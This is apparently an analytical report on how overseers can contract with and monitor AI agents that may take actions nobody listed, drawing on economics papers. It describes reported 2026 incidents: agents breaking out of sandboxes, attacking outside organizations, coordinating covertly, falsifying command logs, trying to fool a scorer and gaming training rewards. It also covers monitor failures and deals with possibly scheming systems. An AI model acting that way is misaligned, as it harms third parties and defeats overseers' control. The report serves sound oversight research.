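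The clause also changes what the agent tells her at the start. Without it, the agent gives up some flexibility by hiding moderate options, but the clause lets it propose them later when it needs them. Suppose she knows of no machines between 0.5 and 1.1. Without the clause, the agent hides only those between 0.63 and 0.97, and she loses 0.0363. With the clause, it hides all of them. She permits 1.1, later agrees to anything below it, and loses 0.0383.

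In this example, the clause helps her only if she already knows of a machine within about 0.24 (about 1.21 times the agent's bias) of the ideal cap. The overseer who knows least therefore has the most reason to be careful with a rule that lets the agent ask for more. The exact threshold depends on this example's preferences and probabilities, so it would not apply to other settings.

### What Italian investors reported

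Some evidence for this kind of selective disclosure comes from financial advice, where advisers usually know about many more products than their clients. In *Limited Awareness and Financial Intermediation*, Auster and Pavoni (2020) adapt their model to this market and test it with an online survey of 1,362 Italian retail investors. The investors answered questions about a financial product they had bought or a loan they had taken out between 2007 and 2017.

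The survey measured each investor's financial knowledge with 17 yes-or-no items, some of them based on test questions. It also asked how many products the adviser had offered and whether the investor agreed with two statements: that the adviser had offered very few products with intermediate risk and return, and that the adviser had offered only "extreme" products, either very safe or very risky.

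As the model predicts, less knowledgeable investors reported receiving fewer and more extreme offers. An increase of one standard deviation in knowledge was associated with a decrease of about a quarter of a standard deviation in extremeness. Less knowledgeable investors also bought products that were riskier, more exotic and harder to turn into cash. These patterns remained when Auster and Pavoni controlled for factors such as wealth, education and willingness to take risks.

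However, nobody checked what the advisers had offered. Investors who know little about finance may not have recognized an intermediate product, or may have forgotten it years later. Causation could also run the other way, since people learn about products when advisers show them. When Auster and Pavoni used only the more factual items to measure knowledge, the link with extreme offers weakened but remained clear. The link with the number of offers was no longer statistically significant in the version with the most controls.

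The survey fits the theory but doesn't establish that advisers hide moderate products on purpose. It also involves people advising other people, and an AI agent trained to be open about its options might behave differently. An overseer would have to test that separately.

Auster and Pavoni conclude that a policy of telling investors about one or a few well-chosen products could lead advisers to reveal several others. Knowing about the machine at 0.8 protects the overseer in a similar way. In their model, advisers also reveal more when their clients are more likely to consult a second adviser.

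### Writing the contract in terms of payoffs

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that it need not matter if the parties to a contract can't describe every eventuality in it. If they can foresee their possible gains and losses, and how likely each is, they can write the contract in terms of those payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

Dekel and colleagues (1998) illustrate the idea with a commuter choosing a route to work. She doesn't think about every construction site or ambulance that might delay her. If she has a good estimate of how long each route takes, she will choose the same route as someone who has thought of every possible delay. They add that unforeseen events matter more in contracts.

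The parties to a contract may lie about their payoffs once they know them. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, shows how to deal with this in a simple case. A seller will develop a product for a buyer, but neither can describe it yet. They agree that the price will depend on what the product turns out to be worth to the buyer and what it costs the seller to make, with each side reporting its own figure.

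Suppose the product turns out to be worth 10 to the buyer, but she reports 6 to get a lower price. The seller can challenge her report. She then has to pay the seller a fine and choose between buying the product for 8 and not buying it. If it were worth 6 to her, she would refuse, and the seller would pay twice the fine to a third party for making a false challenge. Since it is worth 10, she buys it, which shows that she lied. If the fine is large enough, she is better off reporting 10 in the first place. The same procedure keeps the seller honest about the cost.

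Maskin sets the price equal to the reported value plus the reported cost plus a constant. The seller therefore receives the full benefit of making the product more valuable, and the buyer receives the full benefit of making it cheaper to produce. As a result, both invest the right amount, even though they could not describe the product when they signed the contract.

This works for parties who are ignorant only of the details. The overseer in the inspection game is also wrong about the payoffs. She expected to lose 0.21 and never considered that she might audit 21% of the time and still lose more than 9. Maskin accepts that it may be too much to expect people to forecast their payoffs. He suggests bounded rationality as a better explanation for incomplete contracts, but adds that economists don't yet have a useful model of it.

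The procedure also works only if both sides know the facts afterwards. The seller can challenge a false report because he knows what the product is worth to the buyer. An overseer who can't tell whether an agent has sabotaged its work doesn't know when to challenge the agent. *Indescribability and asymmetric information at the contracting stage* (2008) describes Maskin and Tirole's result as applying to parties who have the same information both when they sign and when they trade. Maskin and Tirole conjecture that it also holds when one side knows more afterwards, but they don't prove this.

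Even with good forecasts and shared information, Maskin and Tirole's theorem doesn't cover the usual principal-agent model. It requires a contract that treats two situations alike if they differ only in ways that don't affect the parties' preferences from then on. Ordinary incentive pay breaks this condition. A bonus for high profit rewards the agent because profit is evidence of hard work, even if the profit doesn't change anyone's preferences about what to do next. Maskin and Tirole give examples in which their conditions fail and the parties are worse off because they can't describe events.

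### An overseer who suspects a gap

A person can be unaware of an action and still suspect that she has missed something. Halpern and Rêgo describe a country at war that believes its enemy has a new weapon but can't imagine what it is, and may seek peace as a result. They represent this with a "virtual move", an unspecified action that the player adds to her version of the game, guessing what its payoffs would be.

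They compare this to chess programs, which examine the possible moves to a certain depth and then estimate how good the position is without knowing exactly how the game would continue. In this sense, virtual moves can also represent an overseer who knows every possible action but can't compute where some of them lead.

The overseer in the inspection game might add "some other way to cheat" to the agent's actions and guess that it has the same payoffs as ordinary cheating, except that audits catch it only half the time. If the agent has such a method, she loses 9.16 by auditing 21% of the time and 0.41 by auditing 41% of the time. If it doesn't, she loses 0.21 and 0.41 respectively. The higher rate is better if she thinks the chance that the agent has such a method is above about 2.2%. She can protect herself without working out what the method is, as Maskin and Tirole would expect of someone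 who can foresee her payoffs.

Her protection depends on the guess. If audits catch the unknown method only a quarter of the time, the agent will still cheat 41% of the time, and she will lose about 9.4. If audits never catch it, auditing can't help her, and she has to decide whether to delegate. If doing the work herself would mean a loss of 3, she should do it herself if she thinks the chance that the agent has an undetectable method exceeds about 28%. Halpern and Rêgo point out that she could also wait, in case she learns about more of the possible moves before she has to decide.

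Economists have tried to describe how a person who suspects that her list of possibilities is incomplete should form her beliefs. *Awareness of unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2017) models someone who expects to discover things she can't now imagine. She assigns a probability to making such a discovery and a value to whatever she might find. The theory infers these numbers from her choices, so it can't be used to check whether they are accurate. The earlier *Reverse Bayesianism*, also by Karni and Vierø, describes Asen Kochov's approach, in which a person who knows her picture is incomplete uses a set of probability estimates instead of one. An overseer who doesn't trust any estimate could go further and choose the contract with the best worst case.

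The overseer could base her estimate on how often agents have surprised her in the past, but she can count only the surprises she noticed. Her record may also understate how many new methods the next agent will find if it is more capable than those she has delegated to before.

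## Have AI agents taken actions their overseers had not listed?

The best-documented surprises so far come from 2026, when AI companies were testing how well their models could hack. In a typical test, an agent has to break into a target computer and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, that proves it succeeded. The companies switch off some safeguards to see what the models can do, and use a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, to keep the agents away from real systems. In several tests, agents escaped the sandbox and attacked organizations that were not part of the test.

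An agent might take an action its overseers had not listed because it reasoned better than they did or because it found an option they had not thought of. Or the overseers may have known about the option but wrongly thought it was blocked, for example because they believed that audits always stop the harm. This last mistake is as harmful as not knowing about the option, but it is easier to prevent because overseers can check whether an option they know about is blocked.

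### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit one specified flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

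About 1,200 agents discovered that they could leave each other messages through an internal server that supplied them with software. They shared discoveries, gave each other assignments and developed rules for vetoing each other's plans. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code inside Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

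Nobody seems to have listed the option of using the server as a message board before agents first did so in May. The agents could leave notes with shared credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing software, without exploiting a security flaw. The option was no longer new by July, because an internal team had noticed message-board activity in late May, and staff investigating an alert in late June had traced it to ExploitGym agents using the server this way. Those staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. After the agents overloaded the server in early July, OpenAI removed the shared credentials, blocked the routes it knew to be vulnerable and restarted the tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not understood the significance of the messages. On July 8, agents were exchanging messages through the same software by a different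 method.

Some people at OpenAI had therefore listed the option, but the leaders handling the response had not, and the repair blocked only some versions of it. The description "Agents communicate through the server" covers both methods, whereas blocking a list of routes leaves any unlisted route open.

The incomplete list was more dangerous because there were so many agents. If each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding some unlisted option, the chance that at least one finds it is about 86%, and with a message board, that agent can tell the others. METR found that a single agent discovered working Hugging Face credentials and later the first way to extract data from its servers. Hundreds of agents joined in within hours. An overseer of many communicating agents has to prepare for the most inventive one, even if a typical agent would never have thought of the attack.

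### Outguessing a check that did not exist

The instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these 198.

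Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They didn't submit these flags, because they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, but OpenAI had never built this check. METR concludes that the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

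This search led the agents to Hugging Face. METR found that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. It had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and its investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. Of the 100 agents, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. OpenAI instead describes the agents as looking for solutions. The two accounts may differ mostly in emphasis, since METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

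This is the strongest candidate for strategic depth among the 2026 incidents if METR is right that the agents were reasoning about their evaluator. They predicted what the scorer would look for and warned newcomers not to look at the flags, because the transcripts would show it. They also built tools to falsify the record of their own commands. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though all the ones METR found were small, obvious tests.

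But the agents were wrong about the scorer. They resembled a player in the guessing game who reasons several steps further than her opponents and loses to someone who stopped earlier. As far as METR could find, they seldom thought about deceiving people. They may have learned some of this behavior in training. OpenAI found that agents had been rewarded there for probing their surroundings in unintended ways, and that such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the main model.

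To predict these agents, an overseer would have needed to know what they believed about the scoring. Commitment works in the inspection game because the agent sees the actual audit rate, but these agents responded to a rule they had pieced together from a warning and a published paper.

She would also have had to know what the agents cared about. Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task so that others could learn about the scorer, and agents volunteered. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Some volunteers thought they had already disqualified themselves, so they had little to lose. Still, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help the others.

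### Four misconfigured tests

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a different problem. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, all in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In each case, the agent then ran into difficulty with its task and kept going:

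| Agent | Difficulty | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | needed a way to get its code onto the target | published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a real company's database |
| Internal research model | its target shut down after 24 hours | broke into neighboring systems, then stopped when it recognized a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | could not find the flag on its fictional target | attacked a real company with nearly the same name |
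| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | had made its own target unreachable | broke into outside systems and read one person's private information |

Listing these actions in advance took no special imagination. An agent that is trying to hack something and can reach the internet may hack the wrong target, which is one reason to use a sandbox. The overseers knew this could happen and thought they had prevented it.

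None of the instructions specified which systems the agent was allowed to attack, so the sandbox was the only limit on its targets. To test whether a written rule would have helped, Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 run with small changes. In the unmodified version, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. This fell to about 23% when the company's system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read data. It fell to zero when the operator explicitly prohibited access.

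Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model then used that access in an unexpected way, taking unauthorized actions online.

### Recklessness without much strategy

In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It later withdrew this explanation because the models had seen plenty of evidence that the systems were real. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the model's run one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run itself, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement that the systems were real.

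In replays with stronger evidence that the systems were real, Mythos 5 was more likely to admit that they might be, but it behaved about the same. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time after three more turns. Anthropic calls the two underlying problems biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no attempt in any of the four cases to conceal evidence, coordinate with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the task.

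These findings count against strategic depth. An agent thinking several steps ahead of its overseers would have had reason to hide what it had done, and its plan should have depended less on how recently it had read a sentence. There is a little evidence on the other side, because Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic does not consider the effect large.

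An agent can also get past an overseer without trying to outwit her. When Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

### A missing way to stop

The overseers' lists also included options that the agents did not have. Many ExploitGym agents could not succeed honestly, and the early Opus 4.6 could not give up. It tried to abort the task when it lost its target, but the command didn't work because of another misconfiguration. It tried seven more times before the run ended.

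Suppose that honest work in the inspection game is bound to fail and the agent loses 1 for failing. The overseer then has to audit more than 30% of the time to deter cheating, so the earlier rate of 21% is no longer enough. She can restore the old threshold by letting the agent report, without penalty, that the task is impossible.

Anthropic tried something similar with the internal research model. It replayed the run with a working command for ending the task and a promise that the model would not be penalized for using it with a valid reason. The model gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. If the overseers had foreseen that the task might break, they could have prevented much of the harm in this case without foreseeing any of the attacks.

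### How often models game their scores

The incidents are extreme examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as its designers intended. Anthropic measured a closely related behavior during training, using an AI classifier to look for episodes in which a model recognized a constraint, reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion and then violated the constraint.

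| Model | Early in training | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

In 42% of Mythos 5's flagged episodes, the model excused what it was doing by saying the tests would not check it. In another 16%, it guessed what the answer key contained instead of giving the answer it thought was right. Combining the figures shows that, in roughly 1 of every 100 training episodes, Mythos 5 broke a constraint because it expected the scoring to miss the violation.

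The true rate of gaming could be higher, because the classifier counts only cases in which the model acknowledged the constraint. But some flagged episodes, such as those in which the model made up an excuse to quit, were not attempts to game a score. The tasks also differed between models, so the table doesn't reliably show which model is worst.

An agent needs only one step of reasoning about its overseer to decide that nobody will check. Small-scale gaming of this kind may still be a warning sign of larger surprises. Anthropic tested nine models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The eight production models never carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to be more willing to game scores did so in 38% of runs. This was one model in a simulation with easy exploits, but the result suggests that an overseer could learn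 something about unlisted actions by tracking how often an agent games its scores in ways she already knows about.

### Surprises that nobody noticed

These cases don't show how often agents take unlisted actions, because they are only the ones somebody noticed. On July 20, a week after the Hugging Face attack ended, OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. By then, Hugging Face had publicly disclosed a break-in, and an alert about other activity had led OpenAI to investigate. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It missed the fourth, from January, which came to light when staff collected more transcripts for METR in August.

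Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That is reassuring about this type of incident, but it doesn't give a rate for unlisted actions in general. The search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed unlisted actions that left no such signs.

The lack of concealment in these four incidents is weak evidence about incidents that nobody found, because an agent that hid its actions well would be less likely to be discovered. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. A log would make the known cases more representative but would still omit incidents that the companies' monitors failed to recognize.

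The rates may also be very different outside hacking tests, when agents are not told to attack anything and the usual safeguards are on. In preliminary experiments with ExploitGym, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products.

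## Can incentives protect an overseer against actions she has never thought of?

Rules and sandboxes stop only the actions that somebody thought to forbid or block. An overseer could also try to make harmful actions unattractive, including ones she hasn't thought of, by rewarding the agent only when the outcome is good for her. If this worked, she wouldn't have to list the agent's options or reason as far ahead as it does.

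*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) proves that, under certain conditions, incentives can protect an overseer against actions she has never thought of. The best contract is a linear one, which simply pays the agent a fixed share of what it produces.

### A guarantee without a complete list

In Carroll's model, each action has a cost to the agent and a probability of producing each level of output. Output is what the work is worth to the overseer, and it never falls below zero. She observes the output but not the action, so she can pay only for output. She also can't fine the agent, a restriction that economists call limited liability.

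The overseer knows some of the agent's actions. Unlike someone who is unaware that there could be others, she allows for them, but she has no probabilities for what they might be. She therefore judges each contract by its guarantee, the lowest average payoff it could leave her with, whatever other actions the agent has. The agent knows all of its actions and takes the one that pays it best after costs.

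Suppose the overseer knows of only one action, which always produces 100 and costs the agent 25. If she were sure the agent had no other action, she would pay it 25 for an output of 100 and nothing otherwise. The agent would break even, and she would keep 75. (Carroll assumes that an indifferent agent does what she prefers.) But the agent might also have a free action she doesn't know about, which produces 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise produces nothing. On average, that action would earn the agent 0.25, which beats breaking even, and leave her with 0.75. The probability could be even smaller, so this contract doesn't guarantee her any positive amount.

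Now suppose she pays the agent half of whatever it produces:

1. The known action earns the agent 50 and costs it 25, so it can be sure of a payoff of 25.
2. Extra actions can't make it worse off, because it can ignore them. Whatever it does, it expects at least 25.
3. No action costs less than zero, so she must be paying it at least 25 on average.
4. She keeps as much as she pays, so she also gets at least 25 on average.

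She never had to work out what the agent would do. With a share of *α*, she keeps (1 − *α*)/*α* for every unit she pays. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) explains that this factor ties the two payoffs together, so any unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits her. In the example, her guarantee is (1 − *α*)/*α* × (100*α* − 25):

| Agent's share | Agent's payoff from the known action | Overseer's payoff if the agent takes it | Overseer's guarantee |
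|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| 30% | 5 | 70 | 11.7 |
| 40% | 15 | 60 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 25.0 |
| 60% | 35 | 40 | 23.3 |
| 75% | 50 | 25 | 16.7 |

A small share gives the agent little reason to prefer productive work, and a large one leaves the overseer too little of the output. Multiplying out the formula gives 125 − 100*α* − 25/*α*. As the share rises, the second term lowers her guarantee at a rate of 100 per unit of *α*, and the third raises it at a rate of 25/*α*². These rates are equal when *α*² is 25/100, so the best share is 50%. In general, the best share is √(cost/output), and the guarantee is (√output − √cost)². If she knows several actions, she bases the share on the one that gives the highest guarantee.

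If the agent has only the known action, this protection leaves her with 50 instead of the 75 she could have had. But a share also lets her benefit if the agent has a better action she didn't know about. If the agent can produce 200 at a cost of 60, a 50% share leaves it with 40 and gives her 100. A flat payment of 25 for any output of 100 or more would give it no reason to produce 200.

### Why no other fixed contract does better

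Carroll proves that no contract, however elaborate, beats a simple share, as long as the overseer picks one contract rather than drawing one at random.

We can plot any contract as a curve, with output on the horizontal axis and payment on the vertical axis. Each action has an average output and an average payment, which together make a point on the curve or in the area that the curve spans. The agent will accept only points where its average payment is at least what the known actions would earn it after costs. Among these points, one leaves the overseer with the least, and we can draw a straight line through it that never goes below the curve.

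The line is itself a contract. It pays at least as much as the old one for every output, so it doesn't lower the pay the agent can be sure of. Her payoff now rises in proportion to the agent's pay, so her guarantee is at least as high as before. If the line pays something even for zero output, she can drop that fixed amount, because it doesn't affect the agent's choice, and pay the agent only a fixed share of output.

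For example, she could offer a bonus of 30 for an output of 100 and nothing otherwise. The known action earns the agent 5. A free action that succeeds one time in six also earns the agent 5, and leaves her with 70/6, or about 11.7. The line from a payment of 0 for an output of 0 to 30 for an output of 100 is a 30% share, which has the same guarantee. So other contracts can tie with a linear one, but Carroll shows that they can't tie with the best linear contract if every known action, apart from doing nothing, might lead to any level of output.

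The guarantee is the same if the overseer allows for only one unknown action rather than many, provided that action could be very different from the ones she knows. Linear contracts also give the best guarantee in some settings where she knows every action the agent could take but lacks other facts. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes a version in which she knows each action's cost and average output but not how its output varies. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) proves a similar result for an agent that divides its effort among several tasks.

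An overseer who knows everything about the agent's options may earn much less with a linear contract than with another kind. Dütting and colleagues report that with *n* possible actions, the best contract of any kind can earn her up to *n* times as much as the best linear one. Linear contracts therefore make most sense for an overseer who seriously doubts that her list of the agent's possible actions is complete.

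### Drawing the share at random

Kambhampati (2022) proves in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* that an overseer can raise her guarantee further by choosing the share at random. The agent sees the share she has drawn before it acts.

In the example, the worst case for a 50% share is a free action that produces just over 50, and for a 45% share it is a free action that produces just over 44.4. Suppose she tosses a coin between the two shares. If both actions exist, the agent always picks the one that produces 50, because both are free and that one earns more at either share, so the worst case for the 45% share doesn't occur. She therefore gets 25 when she draws the 50% share and 27.5 when she draws 45%, for an average of 26.25.

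The best random contract draws from a whole range of shares. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) gives a formula for the case of one known action. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) solves the general problem and shows that an overseer who randomizes still gains nothing by offering nonlinear contracts. In the example, she draws a share between 0 and about 62%, with larger shares somewhat more likely, and her guarantee rises from 25 to 38.2. The gain is proportionally greater when the work is barely worth doing. If the known action cost 81 instead of 25, a fixed share would guarantee her 1 and the best random contract about 4.7.

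She doesn't have to commit to the draw, as she did to her audit rate in the inspection game. Against the worst possible set of actions, every share in the range earns her the same average payoff, so she has no reason to draw again. Kambhampati and colleagues also show that letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts wouldn't improve her guarantee.

But the random contract does worse than a fixed 50% share if the agent can only take the known action or do nothing. The agent does nothing whenever she draws a share below 25%, which happens about 30% of the time. Overall, she averages 38.2, compared with 50 under the fixed share.

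Randomizing also works only if the agent's options don't depend on the draw. Kambhampati points out that an overseer might instead believe the worst case adapts to the share she draws. In that case, the best random contract would guarantee her only about 14.7, and she should keep the fixed 50% share. Randomizing therefore makes sense if she is unsure what the agent can already do, but it is harder to justify if the agent sees its share before searching for new methods.

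### An agent that makes mistakes

Carroll's agent always finds its best action. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that may settle for any action whose payoff is less than some amount *δ* below the best. The overseer prepares for whichever of these actions is worst for her.

Suppose the agent can only do the known work or nothing, and *δ* is 1. If the overseer pays 25 for an output of 100, the agent breaks even either way, so it may well do nothing. If she pays 26, doing nothing leaves the agent a full unit worse off than working, so it works and she keeps 74, one less than if it had worked for 25.

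Mistakes can reduce her earnings more when the agent has many actions. With outputs and costs on a scale from 0 to 1, Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that an overseer who would otherwise earn *V* can still get at least *V* − 2√*δ* + *δ*. If *V* is 0.7 and *δ* is 0.01, she can be sure of at least 0.51. She gets this protection by shifting the payments toward a fixed share of output. She can earn at most the total gain from the best action, less *δ*.

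They also find an efficient algorithm for computing the best contract of this kind. This is surprising because even approximating the best commitment well is intractable in general games where one side commits first. However, they assume the overseer knows every action available to the agent, so the contract protects her against the agent's errors but not against actions she has not thought of.

Carroll's argument also allows for some errors. In the example, if the agent may fall short of its best payoff by up to 5, it still gets at least 20, and so does an overseer who pays it a 50% share. She needs the agent only to do about as well for itself as it would by taking the known action. A more capable agent is more likely to manage this, so its greater sophistication doesn't put her at a disadvantage here.

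*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* warns that an agent with false beliefs about how its actions work could fall further short or even reject the contract. It proposes that the principal learn from experience which of several possible models the agent uses. She then needs a list of those models, which could be incomplete too.

### When the agent can cause losses

The assumption that output can't fall below zero is false for many AI agents. An agent that works on a company's software can delete the company's data or attack somebody else's systems.

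Suppose the overseer pays a 50% share of any gain and can't charge the agent for losses. The agent finds a free gamble that produces +200 with probability 0.6 and −1,000 with probability 0.4. It gets 100 when the gamble succeeds and nothing when it fails, or 60 on average, so it prefers the gamble to the 25 it would earn from the known action. The overseer gets an average of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 1,000, or −340. The third step of the proof still holds, because she pays the agent at least 25 on average. The fourth fails, because the agent no longer shares her losses.

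If she knows the largest possible loss, Carroll's solution is to pay the agent a share of the amount by which output exceeds that worst case. The agent then has something to lose, but the contract is expensive. If the largest possible loss is 1,000, the best contract pays about 15% of the sum of output and 1,000. She would pay the agent 166 for work worth 100, and her guarantee would be a loss of 207. For a largest possible loss of *L*, the guarantee in this example is 125 − 10√(100 + *L*), which is positive only if *L* is below about 56. If she can't put any limit on the harm, no share protects her, and she may do better not to delegate.

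She could instead require the agent to put up a deposit. If it stands to lose 500 when the gamble fails, it would lose 140 on average by gambling, so it won't. If the agent could cover any loss, she could sell it the right to all the output for 75. Carroll notes that she would then get 75 regardless of what else the agent could do.

Deposits and fines work only on an agent that owns something. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of corporation, the "A-corp", through which AI agents would hold assets that courts could confiscate. A misaligned agent could use these assets to gain power, but the paper argues that such an agent would want resources anyway and would otherwise seek them in less visible ways. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that even an AI system that cares nothing for people will trade with them instead of stealing, provided they can credibly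 threaten sanctions. The paper acknowledges that a threat is credible only if carrying it out would be less bad for people than putting up with the harm. Deposits and fines therefore offer little protection against a system that could make sanctions worse for people than the harm itself.

The company that supplies an AI agent, on the other hand, has assets and responds to money. Dütting and colleagues note that AI companies mostly charge by subscription or by the amount of text processed, and suggest paying them for performance instead. A customer could give the supplier a reason to prevent harmful surprises by paying it a share of the results and holding it liable for losses. The supplier would still have to control the agent, so this would pass the problem to an overseer with more expertise rather than solve it.

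### When the agent can influence the measurement

The guarantee also depends on paying for actual output rather than reported output. In a simple model in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, an agent that reports on its own work always claims success if nobody checks and success earns any bonus. With a 50% share, an agent that does nothing and reports an output of 200 gets 100 from the overseer, who receives nothing in return.

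The overseer can allow for small distortions in the agent's measured output. If the agent can inflate it by at most 10, her guarantee at a 50% share falls from 25 to no less than 15. The guarantee falls by no more than the maximum error, so she needs to know that maximum but not how the agent would cause the error.

For AI agents, that limit may be hard to establish. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could have earned perfect scores without producing any real output. If their reward had been a share of those scores, the attack would not have reduced it.

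Training has the same weakness. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) with the idea that a model's training reward is a kind of contract, and that reward hacking happens because the contract is incomplete. Making the reward proportional to a score doesn't help if the score leaves out what matters.

### What could serve as payment?

In training, reward takes the place of payment. Developers adjust the model toward whatever earned more reward, so the model responds without having to want money or trust a promise. They can also make it share in losses by giving it negative rewards. But they can reward or penalize only what happens in training, and the model may encounter new options once people use it.

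For agents already in use, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* suggests rewarding them with better operating conditions, such as more computing time, more memory, wider permissions or continued operation. The reward must depend on verified results, and the agent's behavior must respond to it. In 240 test runs with two models, incentive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Allocating resources to suit each task raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. This doesn't establish that the agents valued the resources, since extra computing time can improve an agent's results even if the agent doesn't value it.

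Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, likewise find that offering models tips or threatening them has no meaningful effect on their scores on difficult benchmarks. These tests are only indirect evidence about oversight, because they measure whether a model answers questions better for a reward, while Carroll's guarantee requires an agent to give up something else it wants for payment.

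An experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish comes closer. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, they offered Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, sometimes with up to $4,000 for causes it chose. The model took the offer more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the money. But offering money changed its behavior no more than offering a chance to raise its objections with Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The chance to object seems to have mattered more than the payment.

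*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that an AI system can be worth paying even if its goals are inconsistent, as long as it behaves better when people offer payment and is sensitive to whether they keep their word. The taxonomy sorts payments by how freely the system can spend them and how much lasting influence they bring. A system that mainly wants high scores might be cheap to satisfy. One with long-term ambitions would prefer resources it can use for any purpose, which are also the most likely to help it take power.

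*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes donating money to a foundation that would spend it on an AI system's behalf. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could verify that the system had kept its side of the deal. Redwood Research considers credibility the main obstacle to such deals. *Being honest with AIs* explains that people control much of what an AI system remembers and perceives, so the system can do little to check their promises.

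Carroll's guarantee weakens if the agent doubts that the overseer will pay, even if she intends to. If the agent thinks there is only a 50% chance that she will, a 50% share is worth 25% to it. The agent then only breaks even on the known action, and the overseer's guarantee falls to zero. Her best offer is about 71%, which guarantees her 8.6.

The agent may also benefit from an action itself, apart from its pay, and Carroll's model can include such private benefits if they are limited. If the private benefit could be as high as 11, the overseer should raise the agent's share to 60%, and her guarantee falls to 16. If it could be 75 or more, no contract guarantees her a positive payoff. Carroll therefore considers the model unsuitable for an agent that might steal all the output.

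An AI system that could take control from people would be an extreme case. Redwood Research expects a powerful system that wants as much as it can get to ignore ordinary offers and attempt a takeover. It therefore focuses on earlier systems with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control, which would give up less by accepting an offer. The *Taxonomy* adds that if capabilities improve very quickly, there may be little time between systems that people can control without payment and systems that nobody can afford to pay.

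## Can the overseer learn the agent's responses by testing it?

Incentives protect the overseer poorly when the agent can do great harm or wants something that payment can't match. She then needs to know how the agent will respond to her rules. If she can't work this out, she could try some rules and watch what it does.

### Searching for the threshold

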